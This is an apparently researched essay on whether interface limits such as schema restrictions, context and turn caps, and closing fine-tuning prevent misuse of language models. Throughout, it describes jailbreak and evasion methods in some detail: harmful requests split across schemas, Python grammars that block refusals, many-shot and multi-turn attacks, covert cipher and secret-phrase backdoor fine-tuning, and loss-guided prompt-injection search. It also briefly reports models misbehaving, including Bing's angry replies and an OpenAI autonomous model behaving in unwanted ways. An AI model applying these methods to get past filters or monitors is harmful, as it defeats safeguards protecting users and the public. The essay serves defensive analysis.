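| How the researchers sent the requests | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Ordinary API call | 12.44% |
| Function call | 15.78% |
| Attacker's schema | 52.89% |

Refusals fell by 29 points, from 59.6% to 30.2%, while harmful replies rose by 40 points. About a quarter of that increase therefore came from the schema turning evasive or useless answers, rather than refusals, into harmful ones.

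In the first version of *Output Constraints as Attack Surface*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) hid the harmful request in the schema and kept the prompt harmless. They could also add part of an answer from a model that was easier to jailbreak. The attack succeeded in 96.2% of cases on average, across open and closed models and five sets of harmful requests, with a single query to the target model. They concluded that safety systems missed the attack because filters checked the prompt but not the schema.

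The later version of the paper qualifies that claim. When the researchers ran a filter over the schema, the average success of the simple attack fell from 95.8% to 7.9%. They then introduced an attack that splits the request between the prompt and the schema, so that neither part looks harmful by itself. These are the results for GPT-4o on one of the sets of requests:

| Attack | No screening of schemas | Screening of the schema alone | Joint screening of prompt and schema |
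|---|---|---|---|
| None, plain harmful request | 1.2% | 1.2% | – |
| Request in the schema | 100.0% | 3.4% | – |
| Request split between prompt and schema | 99.8% | 98.1% | 75.8% |

The split attack also succeeded between 94.3% and 99.5% of the time, on average, against GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two strong open-weight models when nobody screened the schemas. Several of these models reason before they answer, which evidently didn't protect them. The attack succeeded only 24% of the time against a less capable 8-billion-parameter Llama model, because that model often couldn't put the request back together.

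GPT-4o judged which replies counted as harmful. All the closed models tested are now more than a year old. The researchers left out Claude because Anthropic's API did not then support constrained decoding for schemas, but Anthropic has since added this feature. An early version of its *Structured outputs* guide carries a beta label dated 13 November 2025, and the feature is now generally available. None of these studies has tested it on Claude. Anthropic recommends it as a replacement for some uses of prefill, yet a schema can control far more of a reply than a prefill can.

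### An ordinary grammar can be enough

A more recent attack needs no hostile schema. Some APIs, including OpenAI's for GPT-5, let callers supply a full grammar, such as the rules of a programming language. Developers use this to make sure that the code a model writes is syntactically valid. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, sent models requests for malicious software and changed nothing except to add a standard Python grammar.

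Across five models on commercial APIs, the average rate of harmful replies rose from 22.0% to 67.4%. By a stricter measure, which counts only code that does what the attacker requested, the success rate rose from 11.0% to 36.6%. The researchers attribute this to safety training, which teaches models to refuse in ordinary language. "I cannot help with that" isn't valid Python, and the models hadn't learned how to refuse in code.

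GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini partly resisted the attack, often writing an empty placeholder where the malicious code should have gone. But an attacker can easily rule out a safe reply that always takes the same form. When the researchers changed the grammar to exclude the placeholder, the attack's success rate against GPT-5 on one test rose from 55.5% to 70.3%.

### What providers can do, and what they have done

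Providers can screen schemas as well as prompts. Screening costs little to run and stops the simple attack, but it is much less effective against a split request, even when the filter sees both parts. GPT-4o, used as the filter, caught 24.2% of the split attacks, and only 5.3% when the two parts arrived in separate turns of a conversation. An ordinary Python grammar contains nothing harmful for a schema filter to detect, though a filter on the prompt could still catch the request for malware. Zhang and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about their findings in early 2025 but can't see what either company has changed since. Cisco also reported its findings to OpenAI.

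Providers can also limit what a schema may contain, which would be an interface restriction in the strict sense. OpenAI already allows at most 5,000 fields, ten levels of nesting, 1,000 listed values, and 120,000 characters across names and values. Anthropic also supports only part of the standard schema language. OpenAI gives "performance or technical reasons" for leaving features out, and its limits are far too generous to stop these attacks, since a harmful request fits in a sentence. Much tighter limits would hinder attackers but would also exclude more legitimate schemas, and OpenAI already rejected 91% of the hardest schemas in the benchmark.

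Refusing custom grammars would be a more precise restriction. Claude on Google Cloud accepts only JSON schemas, so a caller there can't submit the grammar of a programming language. Whatever the reason for that restriction, it also prevents developers from using a grammar to guarantee valid code.

As another remedy, Zhang and colleagues suggest refusal tokens that no grammar can block, so the model can refuse under any schema. If "Sorry" had stayed available in the worked example, it would have had a probability of 80% after rescaling, with about 13% for "refund" and 7% for "delivery". Developers would then have to handle replies that don't fit their schema, as OpenAI already asks them to do. When one of its models refuses a structured request, the API reports the refusal in a separate field outside the schema.

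This may be why 30.2% of the requests in Cisco's test were still refused. But nearly every attack in the later study succeeded against the same version of GPT-4o that came with this feature, so giving a model a way to refuse helps little if the model doesn't use it. Provider software can also force a refusal. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) has a separate model label each request, and if the label is "harmful", constrained decoding makes the main model begin with a refusal. The provider writes this constraint and the attacker can't remove it, but the method depends on the label being right.

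Training can make a model behave safely inside a forced format. Zhang, Lu and Li trained models to refuse normally when the format allows it, and to write harmless code unrelated to the request when it doesn't. They drew the harmless code from a large, varied collection so an attacker couldn't exclude it by forbidding one pattern. On a small open-weight coding model, this cut the success rate of the Python attack from 83.1% to 5.6%. Standard refusal training on the same requests cut it only to 77.4%, because it taught the model to prefer a refusal that the grammar blocked.

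A different kind of training, called circuit breakers, disrupts a model's internal state when harmful content starts to form. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on 50 requests, it reduced the success rate of the simple schema attack on a small Llama model from 84% to 32%. When they combined the schema with a jailbreak prompt, the success rate rose to 78%.

Finally, a provider can check the reply itself, which works the same way whether the attacker used a prompt, a schema or a grammar. Since the Claude 4 models, Anthropic has run classifiers over Claude's replies as they stream out, and these can stop a reply partway and report a refusal. OpenAI's guide also lists a code for replies that its content filter has cut short. Neither company has published how well these checks work against schema attacks. Zhang and colleagues point out that even a better filter couldn't tell some attacks from legitimate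 use if it sees only the reply. A safety researcher might ask a model to grade a harmful answer and return the answer with its score. An attacker can use a schema to produce an identical reply, so the filter must block both or allow both.

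## Does capping context or conversation length prevent misuse?

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes a jailbreak that relies on very long prompts. It calls a shorter context window the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but Anthropic kept its windows long because it didn't want customers to lose the benefits of longer inputs. Later research suggests that this was a reasonable choice, even though long contexts have not become safe.

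### Four different limits

A provider can limit length in at least four ways, and people who want an attack to work can respond to each one differently.

| Limit | What it restricts | The obvious way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per request | Everything the model reads at once, including earlier messages | An attack that needs less text |
| Turns per conversation | Exchanges before the user has to start again | A new conversation |
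| Length of a reply | How much the model writes at a time | A request for the rest |
| Memory across conversations | What the model can draw on from earlier ones | Pasting the earlier text back in |

A turn limit does little to prevent misuse through an API, because the caller's software resends the conversation with each request and can present fifty exchanges as a single message. The limit is more effective in a chat app, where the provider keeps the history.

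Removing memory stops users from building up a long context over several weeks, but it also stops the provider from noticing that someone has asked one slightly suspicious question every day. Limits on reply length probably do the least to prevent misuse, since a dangerous answer can be short.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

Language models pick up patterns from their input without further training, an ability called in-context learning. For example, if a prompt contains several English sentences with French translations and then one without a translation, the model will translate it. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) used this ability to get models to answer harmful questions.

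In one attack, each prompt contained invented exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful questions, followed by the question the attacker wanted answered. A model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse wrote the exchanges. The attack works through an API, which accepts invented assistant replies, but chat apps such as ChatGPT did not allow them.

Anil and colleagues ran most of their tests on Claude 2.0. These are the shares of replies that their classifier judged harmful:

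| Invented exchanges | Violence or hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The longest prompts ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, roughly 340 per exchange, and the success rate had not levelled off at that length. The team also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B on short questions about malign personality traits. About 128 exchanges were enough to make all five models give the harmful answers.

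A varied mix of invented exchanges worked even when none of them covered the subject of the final question, but exchanges about discrimination alone did not get the model to help with deception. Attackers who want dangerous knowledge usually can't write examples of it themselves, but they could write examples on other subjects.

### What a cap does to the power law

The team found that the attack's success followed a simple formula:

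−log P = C × n^(−α) + K

Here P is the probability of a harmful reply, n is the number of invented exchanges, and the researchers averaged the logarithm over many questions. C measures the model's initial resistance, and α measures how quickly further exchanges reduce it. K is a floor, and if it is above zero, even an endless prompt can't make the harmful reply certain. If K is zero, the formula gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, with a slope set by α.

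Suppose, for illustration, that C is 12, α is 0.5 and K is zero. With 16 exchanges, −log P is 12/4, or 3, so P is about 5%. The last column shows the same model after extra safety training has doubled C.

| Invented exchanges | Harmful replies, C = 12 | Harmful replies, C = 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25% | 0.0006% |
| 16 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 64 | 22% | 5% |
| 256 | 47% | 22% |
| 1,024 | 69% | 47% |

A cap with room for 16 exchanges limits the attacker's success rate to 5%, but each exchange still weakens the model's resistance as much as it would without the cap. Anything that shifts the curve therefore changes how well the cap works. When Anil and colleagues combined the attack with a second jailbreak, harmful replies became more likely at every length. If the second jailbreak halved C to 6, the same 16 exchanges would succeed 22% of the time. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also learned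 faster from the examples, and raising α to 0.75 would have the same effect as halving C. A provider would have to recalculate its cap for each new model.

Safety training raised C in the team's experiments but barely changed α, even when the training included many-shot attacks. In the example, the attacker needs four times as many exchanges after training to reach any given success rate. This only delays the attacker if the window is unlimited, but it could be a real defence when combined with a cap, because training reduces the success rate at 16 exchanges from 5% to 0.25%. The team accepted that training might be enough for models with limited windows, but doubted it would last, since attackers can combine jailbreaks.

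It would be hard to change α without damaging the model. The same kind of formula described how Claude's underlying model learned harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, from examples in its prompt. If harmful and harmless learning depend on the same mechanism, weakening it would also make the model worse at harmless tasks learned this way.

### Warnings and filters instead of a cap

The most successful remedy in the study was a warning about jailbreaks placed before and after the prompt, with no limit on length. With a prompt of 205 exchanges, the warning cut the attack's success rate on deception from 61% to 2%. Based on the earlier figures for Claude 2.0, a cap would have had to stop the attacker at around ten exchanges to do as well, which is about 3,500 tokens, or the length of a long essay. The researchers had not yet measured how the warning affected ordinary answers.

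A second remedy, which put examples of refusals at the start of the prompt, only reduced success from 61% to 54%. Placement may explain the difference. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a single refusal example at different points in the prompt of a small Llama model. The attack succeeded 63.5% of the time without the example, 58.0% with it at the start and 4.2% with it at the end, just before the reply. Putting the example at the end lowered scores by less than one point on each of seven tests of ordinary ability. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) likewise found that safety instructions in the system prompt became less effective as contexts grew, and eventually did worse than no instructions, while defences that altered the model's internal state at every token remained effective.

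Filters also work less well on long inputs. *LongGuard* (2026) tested models that classify text as safe or unsafe, and found that the share of unsafe content they caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points as inputs grew from 250 to 32,000 tokens. This was mainly because a small harmful passage is harder to detect among pages of harmless text. A provider could screen a long input in short pieces, but might then miss a request spread over several. The one clear advantage of a cap over a filter is that it doesn't have to recognise harmful content.

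### Are newer models still vulnerable to length?

The classic attack has become much weaker on large commercial models. Chen and colleagues tested it with 32 exchanges on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and it succeeded about 10% of the time against both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even with 256 exchanges, it succeeded only 12% of the time against DeepSeek-V3. These models are now more than a year old.

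Evidence for the power law is mixed outside the original study. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced it on Llama 3.1 8B, but *PANDAS* (2025) found no consistent gain from adding exchanges on models of similar size. One explanation it offers is that small models use long inputs less effectively.

Many-shot attacks may work without harmful examples. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) filled the context windows of open-weight Llama and Qwen models with up to 128,000 tokens of text. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and often better on the Llama models. Meaningless filler text also worked. A filter that looks for harmful examples would find none in such prompts, so this result favours a cap.

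But the same experiments showed that a cap could fail to prevent many of the attacks. When the prompt also contained a malicious instruction, attack success peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell at longer lengths, and rose again near the maximum. No provider could set a cap below the first peak and still have a useful product.

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, separated the effect of length from the effect of hiding the request. They gave 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, either an openly harmful request or fragments from which the model had to work out the same request. The figures are average shares of safe responses:

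| How the request appeared | No added text | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stated openly | 100% | 95% |
| In two fragments | 60% | 45% |
| In three linked fragments | 54% | 41% |
| In four fragments with a missing link | 52% | 40% |

Hiding the requests reduced safe responses by at least 40 points, and greater length reduced them by another 12 to 15. A strict cap on length could recover only those 12 to 15 points. Having the model reason more before replying helped, at extra cost, but didn't solve the problem.

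Longer inputs can make agents, which carry out tasks with tools, refuse more often. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of random text to harmful tasks. GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell steeply from about 80%. At that length Grok 4 Fast also failed at harmless tasks, so an attacker might get an agent that agrees to a harmful task but can't complete it.

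A cap could still make attacks less efficient by limiting attackers to short attempts. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) compared ways to use a fixed number of tokens and found that a few attempts padded with harmless text worked better than many short ones.

### Attacks spread over several turns

In a multi-turn attack, the attacker begins with harmless questions and moves towards the harmful one, using each reply to choose the next message. Unlike many-shot jailbreaking, this works in an ordinary chat window, and it is now the more effective of the two. In tests by Chen and colleagues on GPT-4o, two multi-turn methods succeeded 46% and 89% of the time, while a many-shot prompt with 32 invented exchanges succeeded 10% of the time on the same requests. VentureBeat reports that the testing company Promptfoo measured success rates against GPT-5.2 of 4.3% at baseline and 78.5% in multi-turn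 scenarios.

A turn limit would have to be very low to stop multi-turn attacks. *AutoAdv* (2025), which automates them, succeeded 35% of the time in a single turn and 86% within five turns. *MultiBreak* (2026) also found that attacks succeeded more often as the number of turns increased, in conversations of up to six turns.

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) followed the decline much further. They tested three open-weight models on two harmful requests, with a second copy of each model playing a persistent user. Averaged over the six combinations, the share of safe replies fell from 96% at the first reply to 49% at the sixth and 31% at the fifty-first. A six-turn limit would therefore have prevented less than a third of the decline. The study used a single automated judge and fairly small models, and its figures don't show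 how often an attacker would get a usable answer.

The replies kept getting less safe even in stretches where the simulated user's messages became milder. Salmani and Lewis suspect that the earlier requests and concessions, which stay in the context, keep influencing the model. If so, clearing the history should make its replies somewhat safer again. That would help a user who had ended up in a bad conversation without meaning to.

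An attacker who reaches a turn limit can start a new conversation and try again. If an attack works in 10% of five-turn conversations, an attacker has a 90% chance of at least one success after 22 conversations. *MT-JailBench* (2026) notes that in research on these attacks, one method may beat another only because it had more turns or a larger search budget. A provider that limits turns but allows unlimited restarts restricts only the first of these. It would also need to limit the number of conversations or link them, and attackers can divide them among several accounts.

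### Bing, ChatGPT and Character.AI

Microsoft introduced the best-known turn limit in February 2023, soon after it added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. Prakash (2023) described replies that expressed anger and confusion, including one in which the chatbot told a journalist it felt "betrayed and angry". In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the chatbot's first week, Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive or lead to replies outside its intended tone. The company then capped sessions at five turns and each user at 50 turns a day. Users who reached the session limit had to start a new topic, which cleared the context. Microsoft said only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

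Users asked for longer chats, and in less than a week Microsoft had raised its strict limits to six turns a session and 60 a day. By the spring the session limit was 20. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* attributes the increases to technical changes, including tags that helped the model distinguish its own words from the user's. The session limit reached 30 in June, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns*. Search Engine Roundtable reported that in September Microsoft's Mikhail Parakhin said "nobody hits 30" and that the limit now served mainly to slow down bots and remind people to change topic. Using the cap to gain time to fix the model was sensible, but the problem was a confused chatbot, so the episode is little evidence of how caps affect determined attackers.

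OpenAI faced a more serious version of the problem. In August 2025 it acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that violated its safeguards. The company said it would strengthen the safeguards for long conversations. After an update to GPT-5 later that year, it reported over 95% reliability in longer and harder conversations, according to The Decoder.

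In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced another update, meant to detect risk that emerges over time. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* reports that, by OpenAI's own measurements, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% where a user might harm others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. This approach is nearly the opposite of a turn limit, because it relies on earlier messages that a forced restart would discard. OpenAI plans to explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, where a gradual attack is the main worry.

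Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, went furthest. Salmani and Lewis describe a lawsuit about an adolescent who reportedly became attached to one of its chatbots over several months and later died by suicide. In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. Adults kept the feature, so this is an age check rather than an interface restriction. Outsiders can't easily tell how much it helped, because teenagers may have lied about their age or moved to another chatbot.

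### What a cap would cost

A low cap on tokens would remove much of what customers now pay for. A lawyer couldn't ask about a long contract together with its appendices, and a programmer couldn't give the model a large code base. The cap would limit agents most, since every file they open and every tool result they receive uses tokens. They could summarize older material, but each summary loses details.

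Providers have steadily raised context limits. GPT-3 had a window of about 2,000 tokens. By late 2025, GPT-5 accepted 400,000 and Grok 4 Fast two million, according to Hadeliya and colleagues. They also found that some models with windows of at least a million tokens lost more than half their performance by 100,000 tokens. A cap of 100,000 might therefore have made little difference to users of those models, but it would still have allowed the longest prompts that Anil and colleagues used.

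No leading provider appears to cap context for safety today. The remaining limits are context window sizes, which depend on what a model can handle and what it costs to run. Safety work on long tasks has also shifted towards testing and monitoring. In 2026 OpenAI found that an internal model built to work alone for very long periods behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and restored access under monitoring.

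Developers can set much lower limits for their own products. The online shop's customers rarely need more than a few sentences to ask about a parcel, so the shop could limit each message to 500 words and each conversation to 20 turns with almost no inconvenience to them. A message would then have room for only about two exchanges of an invented dialogue, although a customer could still try a multi-turn attack.

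## What does limiting or closing fine-tuning prevent?

Fine-tuning gives callers deeper control than prefill, schemas or long prompts, because it changes the model's weights. Stanford HAI, a research institute, warned in a policy brief that selling fine-tuning through an API brings the risks of a closed model closer to those of an open one. Providers have responded with checks and limits. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service altogether, though it didn't give safety as the reason.

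### What the customer sends and gets back

Suppose the online shop wants its assistant to write in the shop's tone. It uploads example prompts with ideal replies, starts a training job and evaluates the result, as OpenAI advises. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide requires at least ten examples and says that improvements tend to appear with 50 to 100.

The customer may also control some settings, known as hyperparameters. These include the number of epochs (passes through the examples), the batch size (how many examples the model learns from at once) and the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights). The customer then gets access to the tuned model and usually a report of the training loss, which measures how far the model's replies are from the examples.

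### Why ten examples can undo refusal training

Training makes the example replies more probable. For each token in an example, the upward push on its logit is proportional to

1 − p

where p is the probability the model already gives that token. As the prefill experiments showed, refusal training mainly changes the first few words of a reply. Suppose it leaves a compliant opening with a probability of 0.001, but each later token of a harmful answer with 0.9. The opening gets a push of 0.999 and each later token a push of 0.1. Every harmful example also pushes the opening the same way, whereas the later tokens differ from one example to the next. So a few examples can reverse most of what refusal training did.

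*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists two further explanations from recent research: safety training is confined to a sparse set of parameters, and models tend to slip back towards what they learned from their much larger original training data.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test, reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on their own machines and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API, which then let customers set only the number of epochs. They sent each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories taken from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share of replies that got the worst score.

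| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience, none openly harmful | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, a similar set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because the researchers used different standing instructions with each dataset. Training on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and on Llama the attack needed only five weight updates. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the models had learned to comply with harmful requests in general.

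The last two rows are more worrying in one respect, because they involve no attacker. A shop could unknowingly weaken its assistant's refusals by training it on thousands of helpful replies about parcels. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may lose its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be more helpful conflicts with training it to refuse. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse.

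Later work confirms this on newer small models. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 on 100 harmless examples. Choosing the examples that conflicted least with safety training reduced the attack success rate on one version from 83.0% to 54.2%, but the rate stayed above 52% on every version tested. A provider therefore can't solve the problem by filtering out the worst of a customer's harmless examples. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies when training a model to stop wrongly refusing harmless requests, as an honest developer might, also makes it comply with harmful ones.

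Most of these experiments used small or old models, but larger ones have similar weaknesses. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests that combined fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts on leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. After the most effective kind of training, almost every model scored close to the maximum for harmfulness. Only a very small share of the training data had to be harmful, so it got past moderation.

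### Training data that looks harmless

A provider can screen training data before using it. Qi and colleagues tested this on their 100 harmful examples. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers, and the check OpenAI ran on fine-tuning data at the time stopped none of them. GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged all 100. Better screening could therefore stop the crudest attack, but the ten examples of obedience passed every tool, including GPT-4.

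Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, hid harmful training examples from review. They first used 20,000 harmless examples to teach GPT-4 an encoding it had never seen. They then trained it on a few hundred harmful requests and answers written in that encoding. In a test, the tuned model complied with 99.4% of encoded harmful requests but gave no harmful replies to the same requests in plain English. OpenAI could have tested the model with any standard set of harmful requests and concluded it was safe. However, the encoding made the model somewhat less capable.

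The encoded text in this attack looks strange, so a provider can flag an exchange as suspicious without understanding it, and some models can decode it. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) exploits another weakness. The tuned model has to interpret the hidden request to answer it, so its internal state may show that the request is harmful even when the text doesn't. Simple monitors that read this state caught over 99% of encoded attacks, including some that used encodings the monitors had not been trained on, and had low to moderate false alarm rates.

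*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) describes a fine-tuning attack that uses only ordinary-looking text. A model can usually word the same innocent reply in several ways. Fine-tuning can give each wording a secret meaning, much as two people might agree that "see you soon" means yes and "goodbye" means no. Each training example and each later exchange consists of a permitted request and a normal answer that the original model might well have given.

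When the harmful information is in a pattern across many exchanges, a filter that checks them one at a time can't detect it. The filter must either let each exchange through or also reject the same exchange when an honest customer sends it.

Davies and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested this on GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. They used 61 four-option multiple-choice questions about explosive devices to compare two versions of their own attack with two versions of the earlier one.

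| Attack | Correct answers, no monitor | Correct answers, with two monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded text | 62.3% and 90.2% | 16.4% and 34.4% |
| Ordinary wording | 98.4% and 98.4% | 96.7% and 82.0% |

One monitor looked for violations of OpenAI's rules and the other for anything suspicious. Removing all harmful text from the training data barely helped, as the two versions still scored 96.7% and 78.7% with both monitors running.

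The result is stronger as a proof about filters than as a practical threat. A choice between four wordings carries only two bits, and the questions were multiple choice. To get a page of free text, the attacker would probably have to extract it a letter at a time, which could take thousands of requests. A quota on requests might therefore hinder the attack more than any filter. Davies and colleagues describe letter-by-letter extraction but did not test it, and they say that more practical attacks exist.

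A provider could also search for patterns across many examples. The team made this harder by training a smaller model to use up to nine wordings for each answer, with little loss of accuracy. The monitors that read a model's internal state might catch the attack, but nobody had trained them on it.

### When the training report helps the attacker

Fine-tuning can also leak information without changing the model. If a training example pairs a prompt with a desired reply, the loss is essentially the negative log of the probability that the model gives that reply. An API that reports the loss therefore reveals much of the information that providers removed when they stopped returning logprobs.

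In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used the loss reported by Google's fine-tuning API to improve prompt injections against Gemini models. The API accepted learning rates so low that training left the model almost unchanged, so the loss from each job indicated how close an injection was to working. A program varied the text around the injected instruction and kept the changes that reduced the loss.

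The researchers ran the search on 40 injections from a public test set. As a control, they repeated it with random numbers in place of the reported losses.

| Model | Original injection | Search with random numbers | Search with reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |

Using the loss added about 21 percentage points to the success rate on each model. Nearly half of the total improvement came from random search, which tries many variations without using the loss, so hiding the loss would not have prevented it. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the injections found using the loss and those found by random search both succeeded more than 80% of the time.

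The search for each injection took 90 training jobs and 15 to 60 hours. Google didn't charge for training at the time, and the whole set of attacks cost less than $10.

Labunets and colleagues told Google about the problem on 18 November 2024, and Google restricted the fine-tuning interface in early April 2025. It raised the minimum learning rate to 0.001, so a training job could no longer leave the model almost unchanged. It also set a minimum batch size of four, so customers could no longer match each reported loss to a single example. The security motive is clear here, because Google told the researchers it had restricted the settings their attack relied on.

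OpenAI had raised its own minimum learning rate around January 2025. The team did not know why and had not reported a problem to OpenAI. They doubted that such limits were a good general solution, because honest developers use low learning rates to keep training stable. Google's limits were a compromise, since developers still received the loss report and could adjust the settings within a narrower range.

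### From screening data to closing the service

The measures below run roughly from mildest to most severe. By the definitions used so far, the first two are content checks, vetting is an identity check, and the other four are interface restrictions.

| Measure | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Screening training data | Openly harmful examples | Encoded or ordinary-looking data, and harmless data that weakens refusals |
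| Testing the tuned model before release | Models that now comply with plain harmful requests | Models that comply only on a secret cue |
| Limiting hyperparameters | Searches that use the loss, and some accidental damage | Attacks that work at normal settings |
| Hiding loss values | Searches that use the loss | Every attack that changes the model |
| Offering only certain training methods | Attacks that need the missing method | Attacks that suit the remaining methods |
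| Vetting customers | Anonymous attackers | Accidental damage, stolen accounts and dishonest customers |
| Closing the service | All new fine-tuning attacks on the provider's models | Attacks that need no fine-tuning |

Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models and checks both the training data and the finished model. A training job fails if the data contains harmful material above a set level, and Microsoft tests the model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. According to its *Safety checks* guide, OpenAI runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models.

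Unlike screening the training data, testing the finished model can detect damage from harmless data. But Qi and colleagues showed how to evade such tests. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a secret phrase. The model gave the most harmful kind of reply to 4.2% of harmful requests without the phrase and 63.3% of those with it.

The tests can also be unreliable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 tuned versions of two models and found that safety results varied with small changes in the set-up. Unreliable tests can reject honest customers' models. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer reported that OpenAI's test had rejected a model tuned to plan data analysis, although the same data and settings had passed before. Someone replied that OpenAI had made a change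 to prevent this from happening again.

A more thorough check would investigate each model individually. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes an AI agent that does this. In over 1,400 audits covering eight kinds of attack and five harmless models, it caught 56.2% of the attacks and had a 1% false positive rate. Attacks are probably rare, so even at that rate, most of the customers it flagged could be harmless. If 20 of 10,000 customers were attackers, the agent would catch about 11 of them, miss about nine, and wrongly flag about 100 other customers. A person would have to review every flagged case.

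Providers can also change the training itself, without restricting customers' access. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100 harmful examples and found that adding 100 examples of refusals cut the rate of harmful replies from 91.8% to 23.0%. This worked less well on the harmless Alpaca data, where adding 500 refusals cut the rate from 31.8% to 19.7% and adding 1,000 did no better. In every case the model remained less safe than before fine-tuning.

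*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) proposes a more selective method, which identifies the tokens most closely linked to refusals and keeps their probabilities close to those of the original model. This should leave the rest of the model free to learn the customer's task. But *Safety Offset Learning* describes a recent attack that defeats defences limited to the first few words of a reply. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) argues for strengthening a model before any customer tunes it, because damage is hard to repair afterwards. The provider may not know which examples caused it, or whether the customer will train the model again on different data.

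There is less evidence about restricting the training method. The four main attacks all used supervised fine-tuning. A provider could instead offer only reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies tasks and a way to score the answers. The customer could no longer dictate the exact words of the answers, but might still reward the model for complying with harmful requests. None of these studies shows whether this would be safer.

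Closing the fine-tuning service is the only measure that completely prevents customers from accidentally weakening a model's refusals by training it. It is less effective against deliberate attacks. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that attackers can now use encoded requests without training the model first.

### OpenAI's wind-down

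OpenAI told developers on 7 May 2026 that it was winding down self-serve fine-tuning. Its *Deprecations* page lists the three stages of the wind-down and the October shutdown, and a later version of the page adds the last date in the table.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never run fine-tuning can't start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a tuned model in the past 60 days can't create training jobs |
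| 23 October 2026 | OpenAI shuts down tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and two older models |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining active customers can't create new training jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their tuned versions |

Until 6 January, only existing customers who have stayed active can fine-tune models. Fine-tuned models will keep working after that date until OpenAI shuts down their base models, which is only eight days later for the four models in the last row. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown.

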